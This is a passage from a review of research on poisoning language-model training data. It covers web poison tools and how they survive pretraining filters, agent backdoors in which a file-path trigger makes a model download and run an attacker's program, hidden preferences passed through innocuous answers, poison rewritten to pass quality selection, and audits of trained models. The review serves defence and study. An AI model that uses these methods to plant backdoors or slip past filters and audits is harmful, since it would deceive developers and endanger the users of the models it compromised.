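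This test assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories, because StarCoder2's training data come from such repositories, not from ordinary web pages. The audit also covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it gives no comparable defect rate for real code.

For text, the results depended heavily on the pipeline. The table shows the percentage of documents kept by the FineWeb, DCLM-baseline and C4 pipelines. FineWeb and DCLM-baseline are open corpora drawn from Common Crawl.

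| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes (built from web text) | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Iocaine | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

Poison Fountain text appears to survive FineWeb and C4 more often than ordinary web pages, partly because only 28.1 percent of the raw pages were in English. Of the raw pages that passed the language filter, 33.2 percent survived FineWeb and 46.8 percent survived C4. The poison survived FineWeb less often than those pages and C4 about as often.

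When the pipelines removed Poison Fountain text, they did so because of its format. Most of the text is written as technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. The Gopher rule that most words must contain a letter accounted for 97.2 percent of the removals. FineWeb removed a larger share of real documentation from seven open-source projects than of Poison Fountain text.

More sophisticated scores didn't help. The median perplexity of Poison Fountain text was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb text, so a filter that drops high-perplexity documents would remove a larger share of the real text than of the poison. FineWeb's classifier for educational value also gave the poison a slightly higher average score, 1.21 against 1.14. DCLM-baseline's classifier rated 42.6 percent of the poison above its cut-off, but only 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl.

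Perplexity filtering works better against Nepenthes, which strings together phrases from real text without regard for meaning. The filter catches far more of these pages if it runs after text extraction has removed the HTML tags, because the tags are very predictable and lower a page's perplexity. Among Nepenthes pages built from old books, 68.1 percent passed the filter with the tags in place, compared with 1.2 percent after extraction. The published pipelines that Zhang and colleagues tested have no perplexity filter, but they removed most Nepenthes pages in other ways.

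Small changes in layout could greatly affect how many pages passed FineWeb's filters. Pages from a blogger's home-made crawler trap passed 69.1 percent of the time. When the researchers rebuilt the trap's page format and filled it with their own meaningless text, 91.9 percent of the pages passed. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4 percent passed.

Some of this material has already entered public data. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites run by the makers of such tools: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one Nepenthes page from 2025. The page included the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and the language filter classified it as English with 98.5 percent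 confidence.

They also tested three published sets of poisoned data that other researchers had already shown to affect models. One contained film reviews with a rare trigger word, another was meant to make a programming assistant suggest unsafe code, and the third taught a chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Each survived filtering at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of its clean version. Some of the poisoned text passed more often than the clean text because it replaced short refusals with long, fluent answers. These sets were made for training stages other than pretraining, so the test mainly shows that the filters respond to form rather than to the planted behaviour.

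Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the tools' output, so their study doesn't show how much harm it does. Souly's figure of 250 documents doesn't answer this either, because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain generates new errors for each request. Every defect the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. Such errors might act more like random noise than a backdoor.

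### Backdoors that survive clean training

After pretraining, developers train a model further on data they control more closely, which could in principle remove a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using AI agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. The team included researchers from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the AI company Anthropic.

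They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1 percent were poison. The later training used only clean data and consisted of training on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning that rewarded commands that completed a task. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing "anthropic". A company's computers might well contain such paths, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert the trigger later.

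Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were transcripts of an assistant responding to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software update. After all the clean training, the attack success rate of the largest model was 92.7 percent with statements and 3.2 percent with transcripts. The researchers suggest that later training replaces a learned way of responding more easily than it corrects a false belief.

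The 92.7 percent is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command. A model that produced the command in only 5 percent of independent attempts would produce it at least once in 32 attempts about 81 percent of the time. The largest model produced the command in 50.9 percent of individual answers, which is still a high rate. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead of a file location, the rates were 10.5 percent of prompts and 1.8 percent of individual answers.

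The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave the same warning about the count in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), and added that the experiment doesn't show that commercial agents have such backdoors.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poison, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

The amount of poison also matters when designing a filter. At 0.1 percent of the tokens, there were about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. With only 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 percent of prompts. This result came from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues didn't repeat the test with file locations, but it suggests that a few hundred documents may not be enough to teach a more complicated behaviour that has to survive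 further training.

This poison also didn't have to pass a web filter, because the researchers added it to FineWeb text that had already been filtered. Many of the poisoned documents imitated technical material such as manual pages and lists of software changes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FineWeb's filters kept 1.6 percent of the Poison Fountain text in this style. If the same rate applied here, an attacker would have to publish about 31 million documents for 500,000 to survive. This estimate is rough because documents in plainer prose would probably pass more often, and C4's filters kept about half of Poison Fountain's documentation.

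The evidence on model size is mixed. With the file-location trigger, Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose with size, from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest. The middle model's three training runs ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent, but the average rate also rose with size with the rare trigger.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison, text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This text made up 0.1 percent of the tokens. Before further training, it increased the preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points in models with 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After clean training on example conversations, the increase was 7.4 points in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger one.

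The two results don't necessarily conflict. Clean training may change how a model answers questions in general, including questions about companies, but few clean examples contain the trigger, so the training does little to remove the model's response to it. The studies also differed in model size and training method, so this explanation remains untested.

### Checking facts and sources

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers need to check whether content is correct or where it came from. For code, they recommend checking that the functions a program calls exist and that the program works as intended. For text, they recommend checking factual claims.

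Their results show how difficult this is. They asked six language models to label the defects that people had found in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with each other at 0.92. Some models reported about the right number of defective documents but flagged the wrong ones. The models were worst at finding broken logic and misused functions, which often require reading the whole document.

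Simpler checks miss most of the poisoned code. Among Python samples that used the standard library, 3.4 percent of Poison Fountain's referred to something that doesn't exist there, compared with 3.8 percent of real code. Another check, which compared names in real code with a list drawn from other real code, wrongly flagged 61.5 percent of the names as invented.

Some poisoned text contains nothing an outsider can check. A note claiming that a company's server runs a certain program after each update could be true, and only the company would know. A preference for one aircraft manufacturer isn't clearly true or false.

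Filtering by provenance, a record of where each document came from, avoids this difficulty because a rule that excludes a known poisoning site works however well written the site's text is. Zhang and colleagues point out that people had disclosed all three captured sites on Reddit, so a developer who followed those discussions could have blocked them. But a blocklist only covers sites that somebody has made public, and a website that forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain may not announce it.

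Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Because a small amount of poisoned text can be enough for an attack, they expect content filters would have to catch nearly all of it. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which would work even when poisoned text has got through.

Graf and colleagues suggest more specific rules for comments. A pipeline could remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the main article, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. It could also compare copies of a page from different months and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how often people post.

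These rules would also remove honest contributions, including useful answers on small forums. A trusted address doesn't guarantee trustworthy content either. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 percent of either of two large image collections for about 60 dollars by buying expired web addresses that the collections still used. Souly and colleagues report an estimate from the same line of research that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia. A useful provenance record therefore has to include the name of the site, when the crawler copied the page, and who could edit it at that time.

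## Filtering fine-tuning data when the poison reads as ordinary text

A fine-tuning set usually holds a few thousand to tens of thousands of examples, each a prompt with a model answer. At that size, a developer can run checks that would cost far too much on web text, such as having a language model read or rewrite every example. These checks can find nearly all the poison when it contains something odd, but they do much worse when each poisoned example looks like a normal answer to a normal question.

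### Poison with an odd word in it

Early attacks on language models used a fixed string, such as "cf", as the trigger, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025). Some later attackers used what the review calls meta-triggers, where any text with a certain property, such as a particular sentence structure, sets off the planted behaviour.

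In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make models treat a chosen phrase as negative, or produce broken output when it appeared, across many tasks the poison didn't cover. Filtering the data gave moderate protection but made the models less accurate.

A fixed string is easy to find by counting words. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used a test that compares the suspect data with a reference set:

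ratio(w) = (w's share of all words in the suspect data) / (w's share of all words in the reference data)

The filter drops every example that contains a word whose ratio of frequency in the suspect data to frequency in the reference data is above some threshold. Suppose both sets have a million words, and an invented word occurs 400 times in the suspect data and never in the reference. Treating the reference count as one, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of 400. An ordinary word that occurs 60 times in the suspect data and 50 times in the reference has a ratio of 1.2.

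The filter removed every poisoned example and no clean ones when tested on a published backdoor whose trigger is the made-up word "BadMagick". A second filter, in which a language model judged each example, also removed all the poisoned examples, along with 6 percent of the others.

The judge did better than the word-count filter when the poison used normal vocabulary. One published data set plants a hidden behaviour through examples about Israeli dishes. The word-count filter found none of the poison, even with a clean version of the data as its reference, while a judge given a description of the attack found all of it.

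### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Both filters rely on a visible connection between the poison and the behaviour it plants. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that there may be none. For instance, they gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write strings of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference.

The teacher's preferences passed to the student when both models came from the same base model. Training the Qwen model on text from GPT-4o had almost no effect. A likely explanation is that two models with the same starting weights encode behaviour in the same weights, so the changes that help the student imitate the teacher's numbers also give it the teacher's preferences. An attacker would therefore have to know which model the victim was going to train.

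Draganov and colleagues got around this limit by using ordinary prompts and answers instead of numbers. Their prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. The teacher, either Google's Gemma-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, and wrote very short answers. The researchers then removed every answer that overtly referred to the target. The remaining answers looked like data for teaching a model to be brief. In the UK set, for example, the teacher described an API as "A software intermediary."

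They trained four student models on these data and asked each one roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". With Gemma-3 as the teacher, the students named the target 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.25 percent after training on similar answers from a teacher without the preference. The students included GPT-4.1, which has no known relation to Gemma-3. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher instead, the average was 37 percent, and its data almost never produced a preference for Stalin.

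The strength of the effect is hard to predict. In another test with 30 public figures, the largest student named the target at least 20 percentage points more often for eight of them, including Neil Armstrong and Marie Curie. The rate did not change for George Orwell or Pablo Picasso.

Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. The researchers suggest that most language models learn similar associations from pretraining text, so that all of them associate a slight shift in wording or framing with the same target. They also found that openly biased text isn't necessarily more effective. When they altered the teacher's internal activity to push it towards a target, its answers praised the target openly, but the students named the target or something closely related at most 26 percent of the time.

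### What the filters removed

Each of the two filters had an ordinary version and a much stronger one. The ordinary word filter used Alpaca's original answers as its reference, with a threshold that would remove at most 5 percent of another normal data set. The stronger word filter used the same teacher's answers to the same kind of prompts, but without the hidden preference, so the preference was the only intended difference.

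The ordinary judge, GPT-5.1-mini, first read up to 1,000 examples and described anything suspicious, then checked every example against that description. The informed judge instead received an explanation of the attack, the name of the target and a list of signs to look for, which is more than any real defender would know.

The word filter removed 4.1 to 5.4 percent of the poison, depending on the version and the target. This is close to the 3.6 percent of clean examples that the ordinary version removed by mistake. Many of the examples it dropped contained computer code, whose formatting produced unusual words. The ordinary judge removed at most 1.2 percent of the poison but 7.8 percent of a clean set, so what it flagged had little to do with the attack. In the Catholicism data, it flagged things like random passwords and a credit card number.

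The informed judge did best, but it still removed only 1.4 to 5.8 percent. Most answers contained no noticeable signs, and the ones it caught were faint. In the UK data, it dropped an answer that gave tea and rain as two examples of a liquid, and another that wrote the equation of a line as y = mx + c, the form that British schools teach. In the Catholicism data, it dropped an answer that recommended the film *Silence*, which is about Jesuit missionaries.

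The researchers also had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer, so the student never saw the teacher's exact words. Paraphrasing defends against poison that depends on particular wording, and the defender doesn't have to find the poison first.

Four more defences were outlier filters from earlier research. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for a separate group or an unusual direction among representations. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points that quickly end up alone as outliers. The last defence was a classifier trained on actual poison for the same four targets.

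The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after each defence, in percent. Gemma-3 was the teacher.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 76 | 65 | 46 |
| Random removal of 10% | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word filter with clean twin | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Informed judge | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Rewriting | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
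| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Classifier trained on poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so differences of around ten points may be chance. For instance, the figure fell from 46 to 36 percent after a random tenth of the UK data was removed. Most of the filters therefore made no clear difference.

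Rewriting clearly weakened three of the four attacks on this model. Across all four students, it brought the average down to 36 percent, compared with 56 percent after random removal. For the UK, the average hardly changed. This may be because part of the preference lies in what an answer mentions, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. For example, when asked for three things people forget when planning a party, the teacher listed ice, bin liners and extension cords. The paraphrase changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept the same three items.

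A defender could remove the attacker's text completely by having a trusted model write new answers from the prompts alone, because the prompts here were clean. But this would discard all the collected answers, and the paper includes no test of it.

The classifier sorted examples into five classes, the four targets and clean data, and was right 30 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It recognised the Stalin data best, and this was the only attack it stopped. In the UK data, it labelled only 4,266 examples as clean, but training on those still produced the preference 36 percent of the time.

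### A data set with no clean majority

The experiment behind these apparently poor results for data filters was harder on some filters than on others. In the main tests, every example was poison, so an outlier filter had no clean majority to compare the examples with, and any data it kept were still poison.

The four outlier filters were also at a disadvantage because Draganov and colleagues ran them on representations from a general-purpose sentence encoder that had never trained on these data. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE were designed for the internal representations of a network that had trained on the poison. Draganov and colleagues also describe no clean reference set for these filters. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how the same methods would do on a mixed data set with representations from the trained student.

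This objection doesn't apply to the word filter, which had a poison-free reference set. If single words conveyed the preference, comparing the poisoned answers with their clean counterparts should have revealed it. The judge didn't need a clean majority either, since it assessed each example separately. But the defender's judge was GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the attacker had already used to screen out suspicious answers, so it's not surprising that it found little. A stronger or different judge might find more.

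Mixing in clean data would probably not have made the word filter effective. For the UK, the filter removed 5.1 percent of the poisoned examples and 3.6 percent of the clean ones. At those rates, filtering a set of 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples would leave 4,745 poisoned and 4,820 clean, reducing the poisoned share from 50 to 49.6 percent.

The share of poisoned examples matters more for this attack than for the pretraining backdoors that needed a roughly fixed number of documents. When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean examples, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 were about as effective as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. An anonymous contributor who supplies a few hundred examples out of 50,000 may therefore achieve nothing. A realistic attacker supplies a large part of the data, such as a company that sells synthetic answers or a volunteer who publishes a popular data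 set. A defender with enough trusted data can therefore weaken the attack by mixing that data in.

The type of prompt also mattered. With 5,000 examples, the student named Catholicism more than half the time if the prompts were open-ended, such as requests for a metaphor, and less than 20 percent of the time if they were of medium openness. Open-ended prompts leave more room for the teacher's preference to show in its answers. A defender who can replace only some of the answers might start with the ones to open-ended prompts.

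One experiment did mix in clean data, using 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples to build a backdoor that makes the student model favour Catholicism when a prompt mentions Reagan. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and rewriting. The researchers didn't report running the outlier filters on this set.

Human reviewers might also do better than the automated filters. The poisoned answers looked harmless to the researchers, but they didn't formally test whether people could spot a pattern. A single answer about tea wouldn't reveal the poisoning, but a reviewer who saw British spellings, foods and mathematical notation in hundreds of answers might become suspicious.

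### Poison among mostly clean examples

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested filters on mostly clean data sets, each with a different kind of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes a developer who collects mathematics questions and answers from the public, and a contributor who wants the trained model to reveal other people's questions. With 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reproduced 8.4 percent of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4 percent without poison.

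The study tested three detectors for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality and safety of each example. Each detector ran on the prompts, the answers, and both together, and flagged the most unusual 2 percent. That cutoff matched the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know.

The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of removed examples that are poison, and recall is another name for the true positive rate:

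F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter has an F1 score of 1. A filter that removed 2 percent of this data set at random would score about 0.02. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't score well by removing everything, which would give perfect recall but only 2 percent precision.

The best score, 0.378, came from CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like, when it examined only the answers. Its precision was 36.9 percent and its recall 38.8 percent, so it removed about 38 poisoned examples and 65 clean ones, and left roughly 60 poisoned examples. That is probably too many, because the Qwen model still reproduced 8.8 percent of the other questions when the attacker supplied only 50 poisoned examples.

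In five of the nine combinations of detector and text, the detector found no poison. The language model scored 0.024, no better than chance. Its instructions covered privacy and safety, and a polite exchange about matrices doesn't break any rule about either.

A data constraint might have done better in this case. Some of the poisoned exchanges ask the model to write a question about a topic, while the developer wants examples in which it answers questions. A rule that accepted only answers to mathematics problems would exclude those exchanges. Furukawa and Oprea didn't try such a rule, and someone would have to think of it before seeing the attack.

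Developers also filter fine-tuning data for quality by scoring every example and keeping the best. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this removes poison that weakens a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones and used a scoring model called DataMan to discard up to 90 percent of them.

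The 100 openly harmful examples scored badly. Discarding the worst-scoring 30 percent of the data removed 94 of them, and discarding 90 percent removed them all. The researchers then wrote a program that revises poisoned examples until they score well but still push the model in the harmful direction. At least 91 of the 100 revised examples survived the strictest selection.

The table shows how harmful the trained models' answers were to 330 dangerous requests. A language model rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5.

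| Training data | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no selection | 2.25 | 2.74 | 2.20 |
| Clean, best 10% | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Openly harmful poison, no selection | 4.42 | 4.64 | 4.36 |
| Openly harmful poison, best 10% | 1.87 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Revised poison, no selection | 2.55 | 3.94 | 3.42 |
| Revised poison, best 10% | 3.30 | 4.01 | 3.43 |

Selection almost completely stopped the openly harmful poison, but it made the revised poison more effective on Llama 2 by raising its share of the data. Poison made up 5 percent of the examples before selection and about 46 percent afterwards (about 91 of the remaining 200). When an attacker can write poison that satisfies a quality filter, the filter removes mostly clean examples.

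In the main tests, the attacker knew which scoring model the defender used. But the revised poison also survived selection by two other scoring models better than the older kinds did, so changing the scorer gives only limited protection. The most effective version started from harmful examples. When the program started from harmless-looking ones, most of the poison still survived, but the ratings after the strictest selection were only 2.20, 2.36 and 1.63.

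These tests measured quality selection alone. Many real pipelines also have a safety filter, which might remove some of the poison that the quality filter keeps. But Li and colleagues report that moderation tools also rate the revised poison as less harmful, so a defender can't rely on the safety filter to catch it.

### Filters that know the subject

General filters check whether text is unusual, offensive or well written. In some fields, a defender can instead check what a training example does. Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SafeTune* with models that write hardware code, which describes a circuit by how data move between its parts.

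The poison in the study trains a model to add hardware Trojans, which are hidden circuitry that does something harmful under rare conditions. A design with a Trojan can pass normal tests because the tests never produce those conditions. The code may also look tidy, so filtering by perplexity or a quality score would miss it.

SafeTune converts each design into a graph of its signals and the operations that connect them. A neural network trained on examples of Trojans then estimates the probability that the graph contains one. Like a data constraint, SafeTune drops the design if this probability is too high. A second component scores the prompts for suspicious wording and replaces each with its least risky paraphrase.

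The complete system also paraphrases users' prompts before passing them to the finished model, and this can remove a trigger. The researchers tested the two stages separately. The table gives attack success rates on 125 test prompts.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Cleaning the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewriting prompts in use | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

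Almost all the improvement came from rewriting prompts while the model was in use. Cleaning the data achieved very little by itself, even though conditions were favourable because the Trojans in the training and test data came from the same collection, which the researchers had expanded from 70 known designs. They don't report what share of the poisoned designs the filter removed, so it may have missed most of them, or the few it missed may have been enough to teach the model the backdoor.

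The filter did little harm to normal work. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 37.1 percent of standard design problems on the first try with or without it. Checking structure is still sensible for code and circuits, where harmful behaviour has to appear somewhere in the design. It is much less clear what a defender would check in a data set of short answers about camping trips and party planning.

### Questioning the trained model

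A defender who finds nothing suspicious in the data can still examine the model after training. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models with a planted preference for Reagan. In the simplest audit, they asked each model four direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and used GPT-5 to judge whether something was wrong. GPT-5 flagged the poisoned models, of which there were four, in every test, but it also flagged an unpoisoned Gemma-3 in 30 percent of tests.

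The alarm rarely identified the problem. GPT-5's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40 percent of the tests of GPT-4.1, 30 percent of the tests of Gemma-3 and none for the other two models. A false alarm rate of 30 percent would also create a lot of work for a developer who had to investigate each alarm.

Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another at length and a judge scores the conversation, didn't reliably separate the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one. With the standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 10 for how much attention the model needed, and the unpoisoned one scored 6.4. Telling the questioning model to look for favouritism didn't separate them reliably either. Another audit, which began the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let it continue, gave mixed results.

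The backdoored models were harder to catch. Direct questioning raised an alarm in 80 percent of tests on Gemma-3, but in 20 percent or fewer on the other three models. The rate for the unpoisoned model was 10 percent. The explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has little chance of including it in a question by accident.

Low scores on ordinary ability tests might sometimes be a sign of poisoning. On MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56 percent after training on Gemma-3's clean answers and 23 to 36 percent after training on its poisoned ones. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, the gap was smaller, with 70 percent for clean answers and 56 to 63 percent for poisoned ones. But a developer would need a comparable clean data set to know what score to expect, and a low score could have many other causes.

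The researchers recommend combining such audits with records of where the data came from and with checks of the model's internals, such as comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They didn't test that comparison on their own attack.
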